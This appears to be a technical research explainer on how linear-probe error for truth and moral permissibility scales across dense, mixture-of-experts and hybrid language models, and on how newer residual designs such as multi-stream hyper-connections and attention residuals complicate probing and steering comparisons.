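A more promising approach is to compare which scenarios each model represents similarly. Centered kernel alignment measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models don't need to share axes or have equal widths. Averaged over layers, Gemma, Qwen3-8B and T-lite scored between 0.70 and 0.73 with one another. Every pair that included a-vibe scored about 0.1, although a-vibe has the same width and number of layers as Qwen3-8B. The a-vibe result is so extreme that the measurement may be faulty, and someone should repeat it.

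A researcher could apply this measure to each pair of models adjacent in size, using the same few hundred descriptions of acts. Suppose the 7B and 14B models group the acts in much the same way, but the 32B model groups them differently. The probe error might still fall smoothly across all three sizes, but the researcher would know not to treat that trend as tracking a single representation.

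## How can the size of a sparse model be compared with that of a dense one?

Researchers have no agreed way to convert a sparse model's size into that of an equivalent dense model. Depending on the method, Kimi K3 is equivalent to a dense model with anywhere from about 100 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Studies of training loss mostly put a sparse model's equivalent dense size between its active and total parameter counts, but their estimates differ. The equivalent size also seems to depend on the task, because total parameters matter more for recalling facts and active parameters matter more for understanding a passage. Where a researcher places a sparse model on a scale ladder can therefore determine whether a trend appears to continue.

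### What happens inside a mixture-of-experts layer?

The experts replace the feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately after attention. A router chooses the experts for each token. Attention usually stays dense.

Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and all but the first have 384 experts, of which each token uses 8. They also have a shared expert that processes every token. According to *Kimi K2*, the design is close to that of DeepSeek-V3, whose routing method Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) describe in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. Suppose K2 has read "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and the vector for "morally" has just passed through attention in layer 20. The rest of the layer then works roughly like this:

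1. The router gives each of the 384 experts a score. It stores a list of 7,168 numbers for each expert, multiplies that list by the token's vector, adds up the products, and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is almost the same as a probe's, so the router resembles 384 small probes.
2. The router adds a correction to each score. During training, the correction rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many, which keeps the load balanced.
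3. The eight experts with the highest corrected scores process the vector. Each one returns a new vector of 7,168 numbers.
4. The layer takes a weighted sum of the eight outputs. The weights are the uncorrected scores divided by their total. If there were only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The layer adds the shared expert's output to this sum, and adds the result to the residual stream.

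Leaving out scaling constants, the output for a token's vector *x* is

*y* = *f*_shared(*x*) + Σ *gᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*)

where *fᵢ* is expert *i*, *gᵢ* is its weight, and the sum runs over the eight chosen experts. The router makes a fresh choice for every token in every layer, and each layer has about 10¹⁶ possible sets of eight.

The dimensions given in *Kimi K2* imply that the experts hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million parameters, and each of the 60 layers has 384 experts. A token uses nine experts per layer, which together have only 24 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active count to 32.6 billion. A token therefore uses 2.3% of the experts but 3.1% of the parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also notes that sparse models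 use a larger share of their parameters than of their experts, because all the experts share one set of attention weights.

### Why is there no single order of size?

Total and active parameter counts can move in opposite directions. Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 12% fewer active ones. One count can also change while the other stays the same. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, unrelated to Kimi K2, whose developers increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 but kept the active count at 33 billion. The old and new versions would therefore tie in a ranking by active parameters.

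Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* that total and active parameter counts are not enough. They add computation per token as a third measure, because attention compares each token with earlier ones, which takes arithmetic but no extra parameters. Three of their designs needed almost the same computation per token, but their total parameter counts ranged from 5.28 to 10.02 billion.

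For the same reason, Wan and colleagues say that the 6*ND* formula underestimates training compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that the formula was close for sparse models that processed 2,048 tokens at a time, and that its error shrank as models grew. Wan and colleagues used small models and 8,192 tokens at a time, so attention accounted for more of the compute. The formula is probably good enough for comparing very large models, unless developers trained them mostly on long texts.

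Researchers comparing sparse and dense models must first define "the same size". *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) matches active parameters, so if each expert is a quarter of the size of the dense model's feed-forward network, the sparse model uses four experts per token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) matches total parameters and training compute, so the sparse model, which uses less compute per token, trains on more text. A claim that sparse models beat dense models of the same size therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantities the researchers matched.

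### How much do extra experts reduce the loss?

For dense models, a standard formula predicts the pre-training loss *L* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β* + *e*

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the model trains on more text. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training text became. Researchers find *e* and the other constants by training many small models.

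Abnar and colleagues added two terms for sparsity:

*L* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β* + *c*/(1 − *S*)^*λ* + *d*/((1 − *S*)^*δ* *N*^*γ*) + *e*

Here *N* is the total parameter count and *S* is the share of experts that a token does not use. The last new term lets the effect of sparsity depend on the model's size. The formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but only 68% among the models with *S* = 0.98, which Abnar and colleagues had set aside as a test.

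The weaker result matters more for this comparison because K2 uses 8 of 384 routed experts, which gives it an *S* of 0.979, almost exactly the value at which the formula did worst. Training K2 also took about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs in the study. The formula describes small, moderately sparse models well, but it isn't reliable for comparing K2 or K3 with dense models.

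Abnar and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, sparser models reached a lower loss as long as their total size could grow. Sarkar and colleagues found the same with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. They also found that the constants changed a lot with the width of the experts, so two sparse models with the same total and active parameter counts, trained on the same amount of text, can reach different losses.

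*Kimi K2* reports that loss kept falling as Moonshot added experts while holding the number of active parameters fixed. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many experts as each token used needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 8 times as many. So active parameters alone are not a good measure of size. But total parameters look like a poor measure too, because the gain was modest for a sixfold increase in experts.

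Not all studies agree that sparser is better. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 446 experiments to fit a law that predicts loss from total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, the number of experts each token uses, and the proportion of those experts that are shared. They calculate that loss is lowest when 43% of the parameters are active in a 20-billion-parameter model and 20% in a 1-trillion-parameter one. When they also account for the computation required, the best share falls to between 5% and 9%, which is still above K2's 3%.

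Much of this disagreement comes from what each team held fixed. Abnar and colleagues fixed the training compute, so a sparser model could be larger or train on more text. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total size and the amount of text, so a sparser model used less compute. They raised the active share by making the experts wider and fewer, and past a certain point the loss rose because there were too few experts to choose from. They checked their law only on models of up to 9 billion total parameters, so applying it to a trillion-parameter model is a long extrapolation.

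Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 sparse models and found that, at a fixed amount of computation per token, total size hardly affected the loss between 18 and 25 total parameters for each active one. DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 18, K3 of 27 and K2 of 32. Moonshot found that more experts keep helping. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Moonshot added experts, whereas Wan and colleagues always used 288 and shifted parameters between those experts and the rest of the model.

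Theory gives weak support for comparing models by active parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives an upper limit on a sparse model's error. This limit falls with the active parameter count at the same rate as a dense model's falls with its total count, and the part that covers routing depends only logarithmically on the number of experts. But actual models can do much better than a worst-case limit. In the paper's own small experiments, for example, increasing the total from 16 to 64 experts while keeping four active lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37.

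Together, these studies give good evidence that the total and active parameter counts both matter. At the same active count, a model with many more experts usually has a lower loss, though the gain is smaller than the growth in total parameters would suggest. The scaling laws otherwise differ in form, and nobody has fitted one to open models of K3's size.

### Is the geometric mean a good compromise?

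A popular rule of thumb puts a sparse model's dense-equivalent size at the geometric mean of its two counts:

*N*_equivalent = √(active × total)

For K3 this gives √(104 × 2,800), or about 540 billion parameters. The rule seems to have no published derivation. It would be exact if loss depended only on the product of the two counts, but none of the laws above has that form.

Moonshot's experiments allow a rough check of the rule. Having six times as many experts with the same number active means up to six times the total parameters. Under the rule, this should make a model equivalent to one up to √6, or about 2.4, times as large. The measured compute saving was 1.69-fold. When a developer has balanced model size and training text well, a little extra compute lowers the loss about equally whether it goes into size or text, so the extra experts were worth roughly a 1.7-fold increase in size,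 somewhat less than the rule predicts.

The law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted allows another check, because it includes expert width. Take a sparse model with 10 billion total and 0.5 billion active parameters, for which the geometric mean is 2.2 billion. Setting its predicted loss equal to that of a dense model trained on the same text gives these sizes:

| Width of each expert, compared with a dense feed-forward network | Dense model with the same predicted loss |
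|---|---|
| the same | 2.0B |
| a quarter | 3.6B |
| an eighth | 4.0B |

The rule works well for wide experts but gives too low a figure for narrow ones, which most recent large models use. These numbers are approximate because Sarkar and colleagues fitted the law only to sparse models, and the calculation extends it to dense ones. In their experiments, experts an eighth as wide did no better than experts a quarter as wide, so the last figure is probably too high. Still, the table shows why a formula based only on total and active parameters can't be right for every design.

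Comparisons between finished models suggest that the rule's estimates are too low by a larger factor. K2-Horizon's sparse 36B-A4B model roughly matched its dense 32B counterpart, but the geometric mean puts its equivalent dense size at about 13 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that Mixtral, a sparse model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, matches the dense Llama 2 70B, while the rule's estimate for Mixtral is 25 billion. Better training must explain part of that result, because 70 billion is more than Mixtral's total parameter count.

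The geometric mean is a reasonable first guess. It could easily be too low by a factor of two or three, and for some designs it may be too high.

### Does the answer depend on what the model has to do?

Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same pre-training loss. Sparsity made little difference on tests of world knowledge and general language understanding. The denser models did better on reading comprehension, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. This may be because denser models do more computation for each token.

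To test this explanation, the team gave Qwen1.5 models school mathematics problems and varied how much working the models wrote out before answering, and therefore how much computation they used. The sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than expected from dense models with similar active parameter counts. That fits the explanation, although the test included only one sparse model.

Abnar and colleagues also describe *Mixture of Parrots*, a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues that found a similar split. Adding experts kept improving performance on memorization tasks, but reasoning performance improved only up to a point and then fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameter count.

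Total parameters also matter when a model is trained on the same text many times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and sparse models with equal active parameter counts. The total amount of training text stayed the same, but it was drawn from smaller and smaller collections, so each passage was repeated more often. Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm. Sparse models with the same active count began to degrade at four repetitions and did worse than the dense ones at 32.

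The damage from repeating training data rose with a model's total parameter count. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as sparse models with 158 and 244 million total parameters but only 80 million active. Jha and colleagues found that routers settle early in training, so each expert keeps seeing much the same small share of the text and can overfit to it. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, largely prevented the problem. Two models trained on the same number of tokens may therefore not have had equally useful training, and developers rarely say how often they repeated their data.

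These differences matter for probes because some probes depend on recall more than others. A model with many experts has more room to store the facts that Wu and Wei's truth task depends on, so total parameters may be the better guide for that task. A permissibility probe has to distinguish "stealing medicine for a dying child" from "stealing medicine from a dying child", which is closer to reading comprehension than to recall, so active parameters may be the better guide there. This is only a guess from benchmark results, but it suggests that a single sparse model could belong at different points on the axis for different probes.

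### Where would Kimi K3 go on the ladder?

The truth-probe law for Qwen2.5 shows how much the choice of axis can matter. With Wu and Wei's more precise constants, the law is *E* = 0.147 × *N*^(−0.216), where *N* is the parameter count in billions. It gives an error of 0.058 for the 72B model. The next table applies the law to K3 as an illustration, not a forecast, because K3 belongs to another family and has a different architecture.

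| Axis | K3 as a dense Qwen2.5 model | Size compared with the 72B model | Predicted probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 104B | 1.4 times | 0.054 |
| Training compute | 90B to 400B | 1.2 to 5.6 times | 0.056 to 0.040 |
| Geometric mean | 540B | 7.5 times | 0.038 |
| Total parameters | 2,800B | 39 times | 0.026 |

The range for training compute is based on token counts from 15.5 trillion, the number used to train K2, to 70 trillion, the number DeepSeek's ratio would imply. The conversion to a Qwen2.5 size uses the 18 trillion tokens on which that family was trained.

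By active parameters, K3 is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5 72B. The fit predicts an improvement of 0.004, which is well within its error, as it misses one of the Qwen2.5 models by 0.012. By total parameters, K3 is much larger, and the probe should make fewer than half as many mistakes as it does on Qwen2.5 72B.

Suppose a researcher runs the probe on K3 and measures an error of 0.040. Whether that is better or worse than the trend predicts depends on how K3's size is counted. By active parameters, the error is 0.014 lower than predicted, and the researcher might report that sparse models represent truth unusually clearly. By total parameters, it is 0.014 higher than predicted, and the researcher might report that the trend is leveling off. By the geometric mean of the two counts, it is almost exactly as predicted.

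The choice of model family adds about as much uncertainty. Wu and Wei's exponents for truth range from 0.104 in Ministral 3 to 0.405 in Qwen3.5. Extrapolating Qwen2.5's predicted error from 72 billion to 540 billion parameters gives an error of 0.047 with Ministral 3's exponent and 0.026 with Qwen3.5's.

### Which axis is the least bad?

The active parameter count is easy to look up, but it leaves out whatever the extra experts contribute. Training compute also accounts for the amount of training text, but the 6*ND* formula counts only active parameters, so it leaves out the same contribution. Moonshot's experiments show that models with equal compute can reach different losses when one has more experts. The total parameter count includes every expert, even though most of the model is unused for any particular token.

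Pre-training loss avoids these problems because it reflects the experts, the training text and the quality of the training recipe all at once. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers can add up each model's loss over the same unseen passage and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. This requires base models, because post-training changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. Moonshot released K2's base model along with the post-trained one.

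The reading comprehension results are the main reason for caution. If two models with equal loss can differ in reading comprehension, they may also differ in how they represent a moral judgment about a passage. A sensible precaution is to plot the probe error separately against loss, active parameters and total parameters. If the sparse models fall below the dense trend on all three plots, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

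It is tempting to let the probe itself decide. In a family with both dense and sparse models, such as Qwen3.5, a researcher could fit the law to the dense ones, measure a sparse model's error *E*, and solve for its size:

*N*_equivalent = (*A* ÷ *E*)^(1/*α*)

This gives a dense-equivalent size for that probe, but the estimate is very imprecise. With the Qwen2.5 constants, an error of 0.058 corresponds to 74 billion parameters and an error of 0.052 to 123 billion. A difference of 0.006, half the largest deviation from the fit, raises the estimated size by two-thirds.

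The method is also circular if the researcher uses the result to extend the trend. A sparse model placed this way lies on the line by construction, so it can't show whether the line continues. To test whether it does, the researcher has to determine the model's position from a separate measurement, such as loss, before running the probe.

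## Do the same measurements work inside sparse models and newer architectures?

Probes can tell true statements from false ones inside sparse models. Their error is roughly that of probes on a dense model whose size is between the sparse model's active and total parameter counts. The newest open-weight designs, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, are harder to measure because they don't have a single ordinary residual stream, so a researcher has to decide which numbers to treat as "the activation" before fitting a probe. Researchers can still compare probe errors and the effects of interventions across these designs, but directions and layer numbers from one design don't apply directly to another.

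### What do experts change?

Sparse models still have a residual stream, so a researcher can save one vector per layer at the end of "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and fit the same permissibility probe as in a dense model. But the weights that produce those vectors can vary by act. A dense layer uses the same feed-forward network for every act, whereas a Kimi K2 layer might use one set of eight experts for stealing medicine and another for breaking a promise.

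If only some experts write a permissibility signal, a probe could work well on acts whose tokens are routed to them and badly on the rest, and its average error would not show this. Checking each expert separately takes a lot of data. With 300 sentences, each of the 384 routed experts in a K2 layer processes the last token of only about six sentences on average (300 × 8 ÷ 384). A more practical test is to fit the probe on one kind of act, such as theft, apply it to another, such as lying, and see whether its error rises more in a sparse model than in a dense one.

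Experts also complicate steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream and checks whether the verdict changes. The added direction changes the router's scores in later layers, so some tokens go to different experts. This rerouting may change the verdict even if no later layer uses the direction as a signal of permissibility. Repeating the intervention with the original experts fixed would separate the two effects.

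The router calculates its scores from the token's vector, so they can't contain information about permissibility that the vector lacks. The list of chosen experts contains even less. Router choices are more useful as a sign that the model processes two acts with different weights. A difference in routing may still come from topic or vocabulary, so a researcher should compare near-identical sentences, such as stealing medicine "for" and "from" a dying child. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's first few layers choose experts by a fixed rule based only on which token it is. In those layers, "morally" always goes to the same experts, so the comparison would find no difference when it is the last token.

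### Do sparse models keep features more separate?

A feature is a property that a model encodes, often as a direction in its activations. Models can encode more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap adds noise to a probe's score because unrelated features can shift it. If a sparse model's experts reduce overlap, a probe could have a lower error on that model than on a dense one, even if the sparse model encodes no more information.

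*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports less overlap between features in sparse networks than in dense ones with a similar loss. The experts also specialized in related features when their starting weights favored it. But these were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and large language models may behave differently.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared actual language models, though very small ones. They trained a dense and a sparse model with five layers each and equal active parameter counts. Both models went twice through the same roughly 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. The researchers then fitted a crosscoder, a network that describes two models' activations with one list of features, to the output of the third layer:

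*x*_dense ≈ Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*  and  *x*_sparse ≈ Σ *fᵢ* *sᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is how active feature *i* is on the current token and is zero for most features. The vectors *dᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the feature's directions in the dense and the sparse model. If *dᵢ* is long and *sᵢ* is close to zero, the feature belongs to the dense model alone. By this measure, 18,940 features were shared, 3,226 belonged only to the dense model and 910 only to the sparse one.

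More than four-fifths of the features were shared, which seems encouraging for applying findings from dense models to sparse ones. But many of the shared features had unrelated directions in the two models, and a few had opposite ones. The exceptions were features that Chaudhari and colleagues had forced to have the same direction. They suspect that a standard crosscoder counts too many features as shared. However, separately trained models don't share axes, so a feature could mean the same thing in both and still have unrelated directions. Inspecting the texts that activate each feature would help settle whether these features are really shared, but the researchers leave that to future work.

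They also conclude that the sparse model's representations are more specialized. But specialized features should be active on fewer tokens, and the sparse model's exclusive features were active on more tokens than the shared ones. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the two designs can learn different features from the same text than that experts make features cleaner.

Routing can make a network easier to interpret when developers design the routing for that purpose. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) tests such a design against dense and standard sparse models. In a ten-layer pilot, the wide-expert model scored 0.257 on an interpretability diagnostic, compared with 0.033 for the dense model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a longer list of rarely active features, raised the dense model's score to only 0.155. However, the wide-expert model was worse at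 predicting text, with a loss about 0.07 higher at the same active compute.

### How well do probes work on sparse and hybrid models?

In an appendix, Wu and Wei report truth-probe errors for five sparse base models, using the simple last-token probe with a million labels. The last two columns give the errors predicted for a dense model with the sparse model's active or total parameter count, based on dense models in the same family.

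| Model | Probe error | Dense prediction, active count | Dense prediction, total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.056 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B | 0.058 | no dense family | no dense family |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 0.070 | no dense family | no dense family |
| Kimi Linear 48B-A3B | 0.092 | no dense family | no dense family |

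The measured errors for the Qwen and Gemma models both fall between each model's two predictions, closer to the one for total parameters. Under each family's law, the measured error corresponds to a dense-equivalent size of about 13 billion parameters for the Qwen model and 15 billion for the Gemma model. The geometric mean of active and total parameters gives about 10 billion for both, which again seems somewhat too low.

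These equivalents are imprecise. Dense models can deviate from their own family's line by up to 0.018, and an error of that size would put the Gemma model's equivalent anywhere from about 9 to 29 billion parameters. The Qwen line is also an extrapolation, because its largest dense model has 9 billion parameters. Wu and Wei do not settle which parameter count the law should use.

Total parameters may matter so much here because the truth task relies on recall. Wu and Wei report no harm-probe results for these models, so we can't tell from their data whether a permissibility probe's results would track active parameters more closely.

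The other three models all have about 3 billion active parameters, but their errors range from 0.058 to 0.092. Kimi Linear has the most total parameters and the highest error. Differences in training or design must therefore matter more here than the number of active or total parameters.

All three also replace much of the usual attention. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token and can use any of them when processing a later one. Nvidia's Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba layers, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention, a similarly efficient method that Moonshot later used in K3. The probes still work on these hybrids, so compressed attention doesn't by itself prevent a researcher from reading a property at the last token.

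There is less evidence about how probe error scales in hybrids. Wu and Wei fitted a line to Nemotron-H, a family of dense hybrids, and the error fell with size. But the fit used only the 4B and 8B models, and two models are too few to test a power law. They list a 47B model among those they probed, but the fit doesn't include it.

### What is "the activation" in DeepSeek-V4?

DeepSeek-V4 replaces the single residual stream with several side by side, each as wide as a layer's normal input. Its update rule is

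*X*(*l*+1) = *B* *X*(*l*) + *C* *F*(*A* *X*(*l*))

- *X*(*l*) is the stack of streams before layer *l*, with one stream in each row.
- *A* is a list of weights between 0 and 1, one per stream. *AX* is the weighted sum of the streams, a single vector of ordinary width.
- *F* is the layer itself, either attention or a set of experts. It takes that vector and returns another.
- *C* is a list of weights between 0 and 2 that sets how much of the layer's output goes to each stream.
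- *B* is a square grid of weights that mixes the old streams with one another. Its entries are never negative, and every row and column adds up to 1, which stops the signal from growing as it passes through many layers.

DeepSeek calls this design manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The model partly recalculates *A*, *B* and *C* for every token, based on what the streams contain.

"The activation at layer *l*" could now mean the whole stack, one stream, the plain sum of the streams, or the weighted sum that the layer reads. A probe can give different results on each. Suppose there are two streams, and a permissibility direction gives a score of 2 on the first and −1 on the second. If a layer reads them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its input scores 1.7, which counts as permissible. If a later layer reads them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its input scores −0.4, which counts as impermissible,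 even though the two streams' scores are the same.

The plain sum is probably the closest equivalent to an ordinary residual stream. Each column of *B* adds up to 1, so mixing the streams leaves their sum unchanged, and the update simplifies to

*sum*(*l*+1) = *sum*(*l*) + *c* *F*(*A* *X*(*l*))

where *c* is the total of the weights in *C*. The sum accumulates each layer's output, as in an ordinary transformer, but with a scaling factor that varies by token. It has a blind spot, though. If a property raises one stream and lowers another by the same amount, it vanishes from the sum, and later layers can still read it.

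A probe on the whole stack would detect such a property. With four streams, it would have four times as many weights as a probe on the sum, so it needs the same untrained-network control as a probe on a wider residual stream. A careful study would report the error for both the sum and the stack.

### Are parallel streams interchangeable?

Two streams can have similar representations even if the model relies on one more than the other. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ablate and Rescue* on a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, which they trained and released because they knew of no public model of this kind. Using centered kernel alignment, they found that the streams in the middle layers formed two groups, with similar representations within each group.

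They then set two streams to zero, measured how much the next-token predictions changed, and restored one of the two. The share of the change this undid shows how well the restored stream works without the other. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the change on average, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 1 undid 67% and restoring stream 3 undid 82%, although the two were also fairly similar. A permissibility probe might succeed on both, but the model would depend more on stream 3.

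It is unclear how far these results apply to DeepSeek-V4, which is about 2,000 times as large as Peng and colleagues' model. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their knowledge check, so they measured overall changes in the model's predictions instead of counting correct answers. They kept the mixing weights fixed at their values from the undisturbed run. In normal use, disturbing a stream would also change how later layers mix and read the streams.

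Steering has a similar problem. If a researcher adds the same direction to every stream, the next layer receives it multiplied by the sum of the weights in *A*. That sum might be 1.5 for one token and 0.5 for another, so the added direction would be three times as strong for the first.

Models with hyper-connections can differ, too. For *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), Zhang, Qin and colleagues trained several versions of a sparse 15-billion-parameter model. The loss was 1.678 with an ordinary residual stream, 1.659 with DeepSeek's kind of hyper-connections, and 1.660 when they removed the mixing by *B*. Tencent's Hy4 preview also leaves out the mixing. Without it, whatever a layer writes to stream 2 stays there, so a researcher can follow that stream through the network. In V4, the contents of stream 2 can spread to the other streams at every layer.

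Zhang and colleagues' own design, SimpleHC, saves time by updating the full set of streams only once every four steps, counting attention and feed-forward as separate steps. Between updates, the state a researcher would want to save isn't in memory and has to be reconstructed from the last full update and the outputs since then.

### How does Kimi K3 change the meaning of a layer?

In an ordinary transformer, a layer's input is the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each counted equally. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer choose how much to take from each source. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer *l* as

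*a*(*l*) = Σ *αᵢ* *vᵢ*,  with *αᵢ* proportional to exp(*q* · norm(*vᵢ*))

where *v*₀ is the embedding, every other *vᵢ* is an earlier layer's output, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The weights *αᵢ* add up to 1. Each layer learns its own *q*, which is the same for every token, but the weights still vary by token because the outputs do.

Keeping every earlier layer's output takes a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that uses less by adding up the outputs within each block of layers, so that later layers select from the block totals. The diagram in *Kimi K3* shows layers drawing on earlier blocks and the embedding, which fits this version.

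Suppose an early block in K3 writes a strong permissibility signal. Layer 40 might give that block a weight of 0.6, layer 50 a weight of 0.02 and layer 60 a weight of 0.5. A probe on the layers' inputs would detect the signal at layers 40 and 60 but not at layer 50, even though no layer had erased it. In an ordinary transformer, the signal stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so its disappearance is stronger evidence that a layer cancelled it.

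Researchers could probe the block totals to see whether the information is still available, as well as the layer inputs to see which layers receive it.

Layer positions are also harder to compare. In the seven Qwen2.5 models Wu and Wei tested, the best layer for the truth probe was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. A researcher could use that pattern to choose which layers to probe in a larger dense model. It is a less reliable guide to K3, because a layer 70% of the way through might take most of its input from a block near the start.

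Steering results need the same caution. A direction added to an ordinary residual stream reaches every later layer unless something cancels it. In K3, each later layer multiplies it by that layer's weight for the block, and the added direction can change that weight. If steering doesn't change the verdict, the later layers may have given the block little weight.

### Which comparisons survive the change of design?

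| Measurement | Comparable across designs? | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same moral questions | Yes | Use the same prompts and scoring |
| Error of a probe fitted separately to each model | Yes | Use the same labels and choose where to read in the same way |
| Effect of an intervention on verdicts | Mostly | Match the strength and account for rerouting |
| Which acts a model represents similarly | Yes, but it doesn't show how the model uses them | Add an intervention |
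| Directions | Only after alignment | Test the alignment on new sentences |
| Best layer | Not by layer number | Compare what each layer reads |

The probe comparison can easily favor newer designs. A researcher who tries five depths in a dense model has five candidate probes. In a four-stream model, the researcher could read each stream, their sum and the layer's input at each depth, which makes 30 candidates. The best of 30 will tend to look better than the best of five by luck. To avoid this, the researcher should choose the reading point on one set of sentences and measure the error on another.

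Adding vectors of equal length to different models may not affect them equally. A better method is to increase the length gradually and record, at each step, how many moral verdicts change and how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text. Researchers can then compare verdict changes across models at the same level of change on unrelated text.

Comparing which acts each model groups together avoids the problem of different axes, but the results can mislead. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes a study by Usama and Chang in which the similarity between models' representations was 0.875 before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. Dense and sparse models could also represent an act in much the same way but reach a verdict about it differently. A probe at the last token before the verdict would miss that difference.

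Comparing directions between two models requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers can fit this map by running the same sentences through both models. The 60 scenarios that Didenko and colleagues used were too few for a reliable map. The sentences need no moral labels, so researchers can use tens of thousands of ordinary ones. They can then check on unseen sentences whether the permissibility direction from one model predicts verdicts in the other.

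### What would separate architecture from scale?

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* points out that released models usually differ in data, training recipe and size as well as architecture. Comparing them therefore rarely isolates the effect of any one of these. A cleaner test would train two series of models of increasing size on the same text in the same order. One series could be dense, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and the other sparse, with the same active parameter counts and a constant ratio of total to active parameters. A researcher would fit the same permissibility probe to all eight models and plot error against active parameters on logarithmic axes.

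If the two lines are parallel, a fixed factor converts sparse sizes to dense ones. For example, if error falls with an exponent of 0.22 and is 10% lower in the sparse model at every size, each sparse model has the same error as a dense one with about 1.6 times its active parameters. If the slopes differ, the factor changes with size, and a value measured on small models wouldn't apply to K3.

Training all eight models on 100 billion tokens each would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6*ND* formula, or 0.2% of the pre-training compute for K2-Horizon 32B. Models this small may represent permissibility poorly, though, and the researcher would have to train each one several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

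Chaudhari and colleagues seem to have come closest to running this test. They used the same text and equal active parameter counts, but trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure a slope. They also compared features in general and did not probe for truth, harm or values. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) compares sparse models with dense models of similar active size and others of similar total size, from the same family where possible. This avoids choosing one definition of size, but models from one family can still differ in their training.

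Zhang and colleagues trained models of the same size with ordinary residuals and with hyper-connections, and compared their loss and benchmark scores. Fitting a permissibility probe to each version would show how much the residual design alone affects the measurement.

Outside researchers can already run a small version of the dense-to-sparse test with K2-Horizon, because its sparse 36B-A4B model shares a training corpus with the dense 3.7B, 7B and 32B models. They could fit a line to the three dense models' probe errors to find which dense size matches the sparse model's error. This would repeat Wu and Wei's Qwen and Gemma comparisons with the training text held constant, though one sparse model is too few to show a slope.

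## How well have small models predicted larger ones?

Small models have predicted the training loss of much larger ones well, in one case across a 10,000-fold difference in compute. They have also predicted some benchmark scores, but performance on many individual tasks follows no steady trend, and a few trends have reversed as models grew. Published forecasts of how a larger model will behave on moral or safety questions are hard to find. Probe error has been fairly predictable so far, though only from one model to the next size up.

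### Forecasting GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The company measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the curve predicted the final value "with high accuracy" but gives no numerical error.

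OpenAI also forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*)

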